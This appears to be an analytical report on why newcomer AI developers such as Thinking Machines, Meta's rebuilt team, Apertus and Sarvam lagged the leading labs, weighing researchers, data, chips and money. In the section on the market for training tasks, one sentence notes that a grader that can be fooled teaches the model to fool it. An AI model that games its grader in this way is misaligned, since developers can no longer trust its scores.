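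The chip problem has eased since then, at least on paper. In March 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had made a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines, which would deploy at least a gigawatt of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems starting in early 2027. The Financial Times estimated that the chips are worth tens of billions of dollars (cited in The Next Web, 2026). At the Memphis campus's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the order would cost about as much as the valuation of at least $40 billion that the company was discussing in September (The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*). *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) puts the funding round under discussion at $5 billion to $6 billion.

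Nvidia would probably get its half back in chip orders. Kan and colleagues explain that it might want such a deal because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying a growing share of the world's new computing capacity, and a seller with two dominant customers has reason to help create others.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first large model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* describes a mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video:

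6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro and eleven times as much as Motif used for Motif 3. The company trained Inkling on GB300 chips, which it had arranged in April to rent from Google, according to Doolpa's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Signs Multibillion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026). If the chips ran at 35% of peak performance, pretraining would have taken about 3.5 million chip-hours. Even at the high price the Korean ministry pays, that would cost around $25 million, little more than 1% of the seed round.

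Inkling scored 41 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). That put it three points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the previous American leader among open-weight models, but three points behind both V4-Pro and the preview of Motif 3, and 18 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same month. Thinking Machines acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available and presented it as a good base for customers to tune. Kan and colleagues similarly defend Inkling on the grounds that open models are not Thinking Machines' main business.

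Much of Inkling came from published work. Its mixture-of-experts layers largely follow DeepSeek-V3, and its post-training began with examples generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models. Even its unusual method of encoding token positions goes back to papers from 2018. It takes in images and sound without separate encoders, the component that Naver had borrowed from Alibaba. Thinking Machines ran more than 30 million practice attempts in reinforcement learning, and each doubling of the number of attempts raised scores on reasoning tests by about the same amount.

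The team improved quickly after this first run. Inkling Small, whose weights came out two weeks later, has only 12 billion active parameters, but Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it within a point of Inkling. Thinking Machines credits better pretraining data and a better recipe. The table shows the models' scores on the current version of the index, along with those of three models from other developers (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines*).

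| Model | Released | Active parameters | Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 2026 | 41 billion | 12 |
| Inkling Small | July 2026 | 12 billion | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 17 billion | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 49 billion | 26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | – | about 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 2026 | – | 58 |

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the 19-point rise to more efficient pretraining and a single large reinforcement learning run. The run included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and on many of them an AI grader judged how the model approached the problem as well as whether its code passed the tests. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop* (Constantin, 2026) covers an even smaller model from later in November, which scored 20, eight points more than the original Inkling.

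Thinking Machines made this progress in under four months, while it was losing staff and before any of the Vera Rubin chips were due. It is still 27 points behind Opus 5.5.

### What went wrong with Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, each with 17 billion active parameters. It also previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active. Meta used Behemoth to help train Maverick while Behemoth was still in training. Epoch AI thinks a developer with only outside access to a model would struggle to copy this technique.

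Meta reported a pretraining mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens, so by the token formula Behemoth took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B took and about five times what V4-Pro took a year later. Meta had enough chips for the job, which ran on 32,000 GPUs and would have taken about seven weeks at the speed Meta published.

Users found the released models weak, particularly at coding, and there was no reasoning version, although DeepSeek's R1 had been out for more than two months. Meta also damaged its credibility by entering a version of Maverick tuned for chat on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' blind votes. That version came second, but the version people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Meta denied that it had trained on test questions. It postponed Behemoth several times and never released it.

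SemiAnalysis examined the failure in July 2025 and blamed a series of decisions inside the project:

- **Attention.** To save compute, Behemoth divided long texts into blocks, and tokens could not look back past the start of their own block. A chain of reasoning longer than one block lost its thread.
- **Routing.** Meta started with a method in which each expert picks the tokens it wants, then switched partway through the run to the usual one, in which each token picks its experts.
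- **Data.** Meta also changed its main data source during the run, from public collections to its own web crawler, and struggled to clean and deduplicate the new text.
- **Testing.** Few people at Meta had experience of scaling up an idea from a small trial to a full run, and research groups disagreed about which ideas to use.

People who have done several large runs learn to catch most of these problems early. Meta had lost many of those people. By May 2025 only three of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper still worked there, and several of the others had gone to Mistral, which two of them co-founded.

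### Scale AI and Superintelligence Labs

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by hiring a new team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that hires people to label data and write training examples. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as its chief AI officer as part of the deal. The deal worked less well as a source of data. Google and OpenAI, two of Scale's big customers, reduced their work with the company. Within months, TechCrunch reported that some of Meta's new researchers preferred data from Scale's competitors, which Meta disputed.

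At the end of June Meta put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang. The announcement listed 11 new researchers, seven of them from OpenAI. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT, became the division's chief scientist. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, who had co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher accepted about $250 million over four years. Kahn and Goldman mention reported offers in the billions, though Meta has disputed some of these accounts.

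The offers make more sense when compared with Meta's other spending. Meta's capital expenditures in 2025 were about $72 billion, most of it for data centres and chips. If a researcher makes that equipment even 0.4% more productive for one year, the gain is worth more than $250 million. The same person would be worth far less to a start-up with a few thousand rented GPUs, which is one reason Thinking Machines could not match the offers. A single $250 million package would have used an eighth of its seed round.

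Meta also lost staff during the rebuild. At least two of the new hires went back to OpenAI within about a month. In October Meta cut around 600 jobs in the division but spared the group where most of the new hires worked. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had clashed with the leadership over research direction, left to found his own company (Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*).

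### Muse Spark

Meta released the new team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the reorganisation. It scored 52 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. That put Meta close to the leaders, as the best models from Google and OpenAI had 57 and Anthropic's had 53. Meta also said that its rebuilt pretraining system could match Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. The figure is Meta's own and Maverick is a weak baseline, but a saving that large would have to come from methods and data, because extra chips do not reduce the compute a model needs.

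Muse Spark was a closed model, although Zuckerberg had called open-source AI "the path forward" in a 2024 essay. Just before its release, Epoch AI was still trying to work out whether Meta had abandoned that position.

Meta's results since then are less impressive. In Thinking Machines' own comparison from November, Inkling 2 Small beat the open-weight Muse Spark Open on all five coding tests for which it gives both scores, by 72.1% to 60.0% on one and 25.4% to 7.6% on another. Companies tend to choose flattering comparisons, and Meta's closed models may be better, but on these tests a start-up that had lost several people to Meta had the better open model. Meta is still spending heavily. In August 2026 it hired Luke Metz, who has now worked for OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI again and Meta in about two years. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence'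 Efforts* (2026) connects the hire with a plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years.

### What researchers take with them

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but have never fully written down. In the classic study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories in the early 1970s as they tried to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone. Every laboratory that got one working had been in personal contact with a laboratory that already had one, and even that was sometimes not enough.

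Something similar probably holds for training large models. A new hire's most valuable knowledge may be which ideas failed, because companies publish their successes but rarely their much more numerous failures. Experiments take 75–90% of research compute, judging by the companies Denain and Wu studied. If a few hires let a developer skip a third of its experiments, they free 25–30% of its research compute.

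Researchers can also easily take their knowledge of data recipes to a new lab. Someone who has spent a year comparing data mixtures remembers roughly how much code to include, which filters throw away good text and when to introduce harder material. Meta's trouble with its own crawler came from a gap in this kind of knowledge, and Inkling's developers say the difference between Inkling and Inkling Small did too.

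Engineers who change labs take only some of their skill at running large jobs with them. An engineer who has seen a router collapse will recognise the next one, as Motif's team learned to do. But much of the skill is tied to a particular cluster and its monitoring software, which the engineer has to leave behind along with the code, datasets and records of past runs, because they all belong to the old employer. Large labs also divide the work so finely that few people know the entire recipe. What they do know becomes outdated, so a researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024 had seen its first reasoning model but none of the reinforcement learning that followed.

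Two examples from Epoch AI show how much depends on the team receiving an idea. The academics who imitated AlphaFold 2 knew the outline of its design but not its training methods, and their version was clearly less accurate. By contrast, Epoch has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is true, Anthropic's researchers needed to learn little more than that the method worked.

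Thinking Machines' history fits this account. Its founders knew how OpenAI trained models, but they had to build their own data, software and routines, and their first model performed worse than V4-Pro despite using about as much pretraining compute. The second generation improved quickly because they could refine the system they had already built.

### A small market with very high prices

There are few top AI researchers, and most of them work around San Francisco. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Meta within days. Google DeepMind, in London, has reportedly held some departing staff to such agreements for up to a year. According to Epoch AI, knowledge also spreads between firms in the same region, which mostly helps the rich labs around San Francisco.

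The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Meta had the lowest retention of the four despite paying the most in the industry, so money is clearly not the only thing researchers want. However, most of these figures predate the hiring spree.

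China is largely a separate market for AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, the leading American labs pay junior staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But Kahn and Goldman point out that DeepSeek and Moonshot don't compete for the same people as the American start-ups, which may make it easier for the Chinese companies to keep their teams together.

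Investors are also paying high prices for start-ups. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the lab, founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and compute, raised $1 billion in October at four times its January valuation. In December, Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean raised $1.2 billion for a company with 43 new staff, or about $28 million per person, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. The $1.4 million that South Korea offered each of its teams for recruiting abroad would have bought little in this market.

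The high prices paid for star researchers do not show that they are worth the money. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 and had not released a model by January 2026, although Sutskever had said that it might wait for a fundamental breakthrough. Motif, which had 14 people building models, none of them famous, beat Inkling.

### Were the chips decisive all along?

Compute, rather than talent, could explain both outcomes. On this view, Meta's hires succeeded because the company already had hundreds of thousands of GPUs for them to use, and Thinking Machines struggled because it had too few. Axios makes a version of this argument, concluding that even the smartest approach will fail without billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure.

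Llama 4 is a problem for this explanation in Meta's case, because Meta had the chips then too. It trained Behemoth on more compute than most developers outside the leading labs have ever used for one model. Meta kept adding chips between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, but its team and methods changed more. Published research also advanced a lot in that year. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out in the same month as Muse Spark and scored about the same, on about 10^25 FLOP and without nine-figure salaries. Meta's expensive hires may mainly have helped it catch up with what a well-run lab could learn from public papers.

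The compute shortage is a better explanation for Thinking Machines, but it explains only part of the gap. Inkling had as much pretraining compute as V4-Pro and far more than Motif 3, yet both outscored it. The jump to Inkling 2 Small also came before the gigawatt of new chips. But nobody outside the company knows how many chips it had for experiments in 2025. A shortage then could have slowed its learning, and could also have driven away researchers who wanted to run bigger experiments.

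A 27-point gap to Opus 5.5 remains. No developer, however skilled its staff, has come near the best closed models of late 2026 with only 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. Thinking Machines says that its future models will use more compute at every stage of training.

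## Apertus and Sarvam: public hardware and scarce data

Thinking Machines rented its chips with private money. In Switzerland and India, the state supplied chips to the teams behind Apertus and Sarvam. Both teams also had less text to train on than the leading labs. The Apertus researchers left out any web page whose owner objects to AI training. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, wanted to serve speakers of Indian languages, which have relatively little text online.

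### Fifteen trillion tokens on a public supercomputer

Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, whose Alps machine has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a run on up to 4,096 of them, 38% of the machine. In September 2025 the team released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the data. They pretrained the models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the tokens in languages other than English.

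The Apertus technical report estimates that the larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours. A GH200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the run reached roughly 31% of the chips' peak speed, which is normal. The total is twice what DeepSeek used for V3 and nearly seven times what Motif used for Motif 3.

Apertus got less out of that compute because all 70 billion parameters are active for every token. The team had looked at mixtures of experts but had not tested them enough to risk using one. Late in the run, it tried 8-bit arithmetic, which made training 26% faster, but the loss jumped after about 300 billion tokens and the engineers went back to 16 bits. DeepSeek and Motif both got 8-bit training to work. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, was also too low, but the tight schedule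 left them no time to check.

### What honouring opt-outs cost

Most web text for training comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of pages that goes back to 2008. Site owners can block crawlers with a file called robots.txt, and Common Crawl obeys the version in place when it visits. If an owner adds a block in 2024, the older copies stay in the archive, and other developers generally keep using them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Apertus went further and also applied opt-outs to copies archived before the owner opted out.

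The team collected the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language domains that supply the most text, and of a million domains in other languages. It then deleted all text from 2013 to 2024 that those files closed to AI crawlers. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. The team also used only permissively licensed code and excluded some tokens from the training objective to prevent the model from memorising long passages.

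Some of the same researchers measured how opt-outs affect model quality (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*). They trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the blocked pages and one without. Average scores across ten tests of general knowledge were almost the same, at 42.5% with the blocked pages and 42.8% without them. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

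One reason is that other sites repost the same material. Before filtering, 0.35% of the documents shared a passage of 50 words or word-pieces with The New York Times, and after filtering 0.27% did. The models trained without blocked pages did do worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at spotting subtly falsified claims. They also did worse on medical knowledge, since several big health publishers block AI crawlers.

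These results probably understate the loss for a large model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters has little room for specialist facts even if its training data includes them, and Apertus has 47 times as many parameters. The experiment also covers only pages that were on the open web at some point, so it doesn't measure what Apertus lost by not having the licensed and undisclosed collections that closed developers use.

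### Apertus in use

Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, interviewed people who had used the model for a year. The canton of Ticino is moving the translation of its administrative documents to Apertus, and the Ticino company Artificialy often prefers it for Switzerland's four national languages. But on the Apertus team's own benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter model is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* has no Intelligence Index score for it because no public service is available to test it through.

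The successor, Apertus 1.5, came out on July 24, 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents the release as a step from text models to multimodal reasoners. It accepts images, has an optional reasoning mode and handles texts four times as long as its predecessor could. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that the team continued pretraining the original models instead of training new ones, with 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. The large model's extra training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth of the original run.

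Liip, a Zurich agency that tests Apertus in a search tool for city residents, told Ibrahim that version 1.5 gives more useful answers and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. It still strays too far from its sources for client work. The Apertus team plans Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, has said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

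### Sarvam and the IndiaAI Mission

India's government pays for computing through the IndiaAI Mission. According to the government's Press Information Bureau, the programme chose 12 organisations to build Indian foundation models, including Sarvam, whose support is worth ₹246.72 crore (about $27 million). Press reports in 2025 put Sarvam's allocation at 4,096 H100s for six months, as many chips as Apertus used at its peak.

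Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government will receive shares in return for the subsidised compute, through convertible instruments, in a round that values the company at $1.5 billion. A 1-2% stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, so India may receive shares worth about what it spent.

Sarvam's previous model, Sarvam M, started from Mistral Small. In February 2026 the company announced two mixture-of-experts models that it had trained from scratch in India. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports 16 trillion tokens of pretraining data for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger. The models have about 2.4 billion and 10 billion active parameters respectively, so by the token formula the two runs together took just under 10^24 FLOP.

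### Text in Indian languages

India's constitution officially recognizes 22 languages, and most models cover fewer than half of them. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) identified ten models built or tuned for an Indian language. All ten covered Hindi, and most covered nine others. Text is very scarce even for widely spoken languages. More than 70 million people speak Tamil, but a Tamil-only model released in July 2026 was trained on only 4 billion Tamil tokens, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026). Sarvam used 3,000 times as many tokens for its 105B model. Most open Tamil models therefore adapt a foreign one.

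Scarcity also lowers quality, because a developer with little text can't discard any of it. The Apertus team filtered web text for quality in only 20 languages besides English and left the rest unfiltered for quality, because the amount of available text drops quickly beyond those 20.

The usual remedy for scarce data is translation. Sangraha, a public collection that the Indian research group AI4Bharat released in 2024, has about 251 billion tokens in 22 languages. Nearly two-thirds of them came from machine translation and transliteration, largely of English Wikipedia. Sarvam's co-founder and chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, helped found AI4Bharat. For its own models, Sarvam built pipelines that generate synthetic text in every category of its data. It devoted a "substantial portion" of the training budget to the ten most-spoken Indian languages but did not publish how much of that text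 is synthetic. Jais 3's developers had to do much the same for Arabic.

Translated text teaches a model grammar and vocabulary, but its subject matter is mostly what English speakers chose to write about. Sarvam's own test of Indian languages has a similar weakness. The company translated 110 English prompts into the 22 languages, and Google's Gemini 3 judged the models' answers in pairs. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average. This is good evidence that the model is fluent, but weak evidence that it knows things about India that its rivals don't.

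Sarvam used outside data and help, although Kumar has said that it built everything from scratch "with no data dependency". NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* lists its Nemotron datasets, the main source of Motif 3's pretraining data, among the products Sarvam used. Sarvam says it took many of its post-training prompts from open datasets. NVIDIA's engineers also helped build the models.

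### Independent results

Sarvam's benchmark tables show the 105B model level with open-weight models of its size. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) does not.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge; Sarvam's figures) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science; Sarvam's figures) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software; Sarvam's figures) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
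| Intelligence Index, April 2026 (Artificial Analysis) | 18 | 23 | 33 |

The 105B model scored 18, level with Llama 4 Maverick and far behind that month's leaders. Sarvam 30B scored 12, ten points below a 2025 Qwen model of the same size. The 105B model did best on tasks that required using tools, where it beat GLM-4.5-Air. It did worst on tasks in a computer terminal, completing 1.5% of the hard ones compared with GLM's 20.5%. On AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones on a scale from −100 to 100, it scored −60, largely because it guesses when it should decline to answer.

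More Hindi or Tamil text would not fix these failures. The model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and could pass the older exams, but it had too little good training data for long tasks and for admitting ignorance. Developers have to write, build or buy that kind of data.

### The market for tasks and environments

A reinforcement learning task consists of an instruction, an environment in which the model can act (such as a copy of a shopping site or a software project), and a grader that scores the result. The grader is often the hardest part. If grading software can be fooled, training teaches the model to fool it. When no program can check the answer, as with a legal memo, developers pay a lawyer to list what a good memo must contain, and another model grades the memo against that list.

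Sarvam found that most public collections of prompts were easy, repetitive and of low quality, so it wrote its own. It discarded every task that its models always or never solved, then used most of its attempts on tasks that the model solved some of the time, because the model could learn the most from those.

Buying tasks and environments is expensive. Epoch AI, which interviewed people in the business, reported in January 2026 that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. SemiAnalysis put the cost of a website replica at around $20,000. Mercor, which recruits doctors, bankers and other professionals to write tasks, paid them more than $85 an hour on average in late 2025. According to The Information, Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026) says Sarvam raised $345 million in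 2026, about a third of that amount. Prices have probably changed since, but the gap between the two companies is unlikely to have closed.

At those prices, Sarvam's entire state support would buy between 13,000 and 135,000 tasks, with nothing left for chips. Thinking Machines used hundreds of thousands of coding tasks for Inkling 2 Small, and those tasks would have cost at least $40 million at the lowest price. Developers with less money generate tasks automatically from public code, or use other models to write them, as Motif did. South Korea's data budget for 2027 is one of the few public budgets large enough to buy tasks on the leading labs' scale.

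Nobody sells the third kind of data, users' interactions, in the same way, so a developer gets it by running a popular product or buying a company that has one, as SpaceX did with Cursor. Apertus had none for its first year. In September 2026 Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant Lumo, and users can now choose to send anonymised feedback to the researchers. Schlag called such feedback "the one ingredient that open models have been missing". Sarvam has its own assistant, Indus, and a platform for voice and chat agents. But India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, so OpenAI probably sees more Hindi conversations than Sarvam.

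### Too little data or too small an effort?

The opt-out rule does not explain well why Apertus is two years behind, since it removed only 8% of the English tokens. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, who works with Apertus daily, expects only a "slight quality gap" from relying on open data. The pretraining run was sizeable, but the work around it was small in scale. The team tested its design changes mainly on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Its post-training in 2025 used example answers and comparisons between answers, a year after OpenAI had shown what reinforcement learning on checkable problems could do. The team's data rules may have hurt post-training more than pretraining, since it also dropped post-training data with restrictive licences.

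Compute would still limit the Swiss if they tried to reach the frontier. All of Alps, running for three months at 30% of peak, would supply about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Mistral Large 4's training used and a twentieth of what Grok 4's used. Apertus already uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, concedes that people argue about the allocation.

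Sarvam blames scale, noting that the newest models from other labs come from much larger clusters and budgets. That is true of the leading labs but does not explain Sarvam's own case well. At 30% of peak throughput, 4,096 H100s could have completed both of its final pretraining runs in about nine days, or 5% of a six-month allocation. Even if the chips arrived late and synthetic data and experiments took most of the time, Sarvam had enough compute to train a much larger model.

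Motif 3 is the most useful comparison. It was pretrained on about as many tokens as Sarvam 105B and has only slightly more active parameters, yet it scored 29 points higher in August. Its larger total size helps it store facts, it came out about five months later, and the index had probably changed in between. Even so, such a wide gap after similar pretraining suggests that post-training made the difference. Motif had trained specialists for terminal tasks and for declining to answer, Sarvam's two weakest areas. The data that limited Sarvam was therefore mainly practice tasks. The shortage of Indian-language text limits what the model can know about India, but the mostly English index hardly measures that.

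Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam has since announced a model with over a trillion parameters, again from scratch. If it took as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the 4,096 H100s would need about three months. The company is also preparing to host other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones, as Mistral does. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company with subsidised chips should have to explain this hosting plan, but they blame the government more for picking champions without building an industry around them.

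## Which inputs held the newcomers back

The newcomers ran short of different inputs. The table rates each newcomer's inputs as ample, limited or binding, with binding meaning the likely bottleneck. The ratings are judgements of whether the inputs were enough for the next goal above the one the newcomer reached. For example, Motif's 768 chips were plenty to train a sound model but too few to match Moonshot.

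| Newcomer | Researchers | Data | Engineering | Money | Chips | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Binding | Limited | Binding | Ample | Ample | Best closed models, briefly |
| DeepSeek | Ample | Limited | Ample | Ample | Binding | Among the best open-weight models |
| Moonshot | Ample | Limited | Ample | Limited | Binding | Best open-weight model |
| Mistral | Ample | Binding | Limited | Limited | Limited | Sound model |
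| LG and SK Telecom | Binding | Limited | Limited | Ample | Limited | Sound model |
| Motif | Ample | Limited | Ample | Limited | Binding | Sound model |
| United Arab Emirates | Limited | Limited | Limited | Ample | Limited | Sound model |
| Saudi Arabia | Binding | Limited | Limited | Ample | Limited | None yet at a competitive size |
| Meta, early 2025 | Binding | Limited | Limited | Ample | Ample | Sound model, barely |
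| Meta, 2026 | Ample | Limited | Ample | Ample | Ample | Close to the best closed models |
| Thinking Machines | Limited | Binding | Limited | Ample | Limited | Sound model |
| Apertus | Limited | Binding | Limited | Limited | Limited | Sound model |
| Sarvam | Limited | Binding | Limited | Limited | Limited | Sound model |

xAI has two binding inputs because it is hard to separate the loss of its pretraining team from its inefficient training software. The UAE has none because its own priorities seem to have mattered more than any shortage. Where data is binding, the missing data was mostly practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A skilled team can write many of those itself, so these ratings are partly about people.

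The table never lists money as the binding constraint, which understates its importance. With better post-training, Mistral could match the best open-weight models on its present budget, but to match Anthropic's models it would need clusters it cannot afford.

### Four comparisons

The cleanest comparison is between Motif and the larger Korean teams. LG and SK Telecom got similar help from the state, had joined the contest about six months earlier and could add chips of their own. Yet both start-ups, Motif and Upstage, outscored them on the Intelligence Index. Kan and colleagues add that the start-ups' models were less than half the size of the conglomerates', and they attribute the result to focus. The comparison is weakened because Motif's advantage was in engineering as well as research, and because the size of its lead depends on how far one trusts the index. But even if tuning to the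 tests explained half of the gap, the start-ups would still be ahead, whereas a ranking by money and chips would have put the conglomerates first.

Meta kept the same owner and huge budget when it rebuilt its AI team, so its results before and after are a fair comparison of the two teams. Its scores rose steeply between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, but it was also adding chips quickly. The Information reports that a specialist team replaced ordinary processors with GPUs in five existing data centres within months, and that Meta put up tents to house more. The comparison therefore shows only that money and chips were not enough with the old team. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Meta's newer Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index, according to Franzen. Meta had far more chips than Moonshot, but its rebuilt team had not yet used them to take the lead.

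The effect of Mistral's own cluster is much harder to assess. Large 4 was trained on chips that were together about three times as fast as those used for Large 3, and it scored 15 points higher on the index, although the two scores come from different versions of the index. But Large 4 was also Mistral's first large model that could reason. Small 4's win over Large 3 suggests that reasoning could account for much of the gain, and there is no way to tell how much came from the cluster.

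The comparison between the Gulf states and DeepSeek is the weakest of the four because they differ in nearly everything. It still helps test whether chip controls explain the difference in results, because American rules restricted chip sales to both. The Emirati K2 Horizon family took nearly as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, yet its largest model scored 31 and V4-Pro scored 44. The scores may come from different versions of the index. Chip controls can't explain that gap, but experience could, and so could spreading the compute over six models.

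Amazon is a rougher test of how much money and chips matter. It runs one of the world's largest clouds and designs its own AI chips, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on December 1, according to Raschka. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out.

### Does the bottleneck depend on the goal?

Skill and focus probably decide whether a newcomer can train a sound model, because the compute for one is affordable. Motif spent about $15 million on compute, and every other newcomer in the table had access to at least that much. Saudi Arabia had the money and some chips but turned to Mistral for researchers.

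Among the best open-weight models, pretraining compute predicts scores poorly. In July 2026, Motif's preview tied with V4-Pro using about a tenth of the pretraining compute, while Inkling used slightly more than V4-Pro and scored below both. Kimi K3 probably used only twice as much as V4-Pro and scored 13 points higher. The comparison slightly favours the other models because V4-Pro was three months older.

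A final run the size of K3's is not expensive either. At 35% of peak, 2 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.3 million Blackwell chip-hours, which would cost $34 million at $5.40 an hour. Mistral and Thinking Machines could both pay that many times over, but they lacked Moonshot's experience with reinforcement learning at scale, and perhaps the experiments behind it.

Three newcomers have come close to matching the best closed models, scoring within about five points of the top of the index. xAI and Meta did it with hundreds of thousands of chips. Moonshot did it with far fewer, but its K3 model was probably weaker than its index score suggested. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured K3's hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of their tests, in which a model is given a software flaw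 and must build a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Hacking is only one skill, and Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro is much better at software-security work.

At this level, newcomers may lack compute for experiments more than compute for the final training run. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' chips can test far fewer ideas, and copying helps only after someone else has tested them. This is an inference, because nobody outside the labs can see how many of their experiments succeed. Having enough chips is also not sufficient, since xAI had more than it needed for experiments and still fell behind.

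### Does scale shut newcomers out?

Some observers think the clusters now under construction have permanently put the frontier out of newcomers' reach. Suppose a small team discovers a much better training method. To get its full value, the team needs a cluster as large as the leaders', which costs tens of billions of dollars and takes a year or two to build. Meanwhile, the leading labs learn of the method from a paper, a new employee or the news that it works. They can apply it on clusters they already have and train a stronger model than the team that discovered it. At the Memphis campus's price per gigawatt, a 5-gigawatt campus would cost nearly $190 billion, so each generation of clusters raises the cost of entry.

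The quick spread of reasoning models after o1 fits this account, and so does the speed of releases. SemiAnalysis calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 120 days before that. Open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of this period. At that pace, the two companies release about three models in 4.8 months.

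A newcomer can rent chips instead of building its own campus, and outside investors may help it buy them. Kan and colleagues describe a $500 billion memorandum between Nvidia and some of the world's largest investors. It is not a loan, but it would let start-ups such as Thinking Machines buy chips with money from pension funds, insurers and private lenders. xAI broke in by building its own cluster, but the world's largest cluster in November 2026 had 15 times the computing power of xAI's first one.

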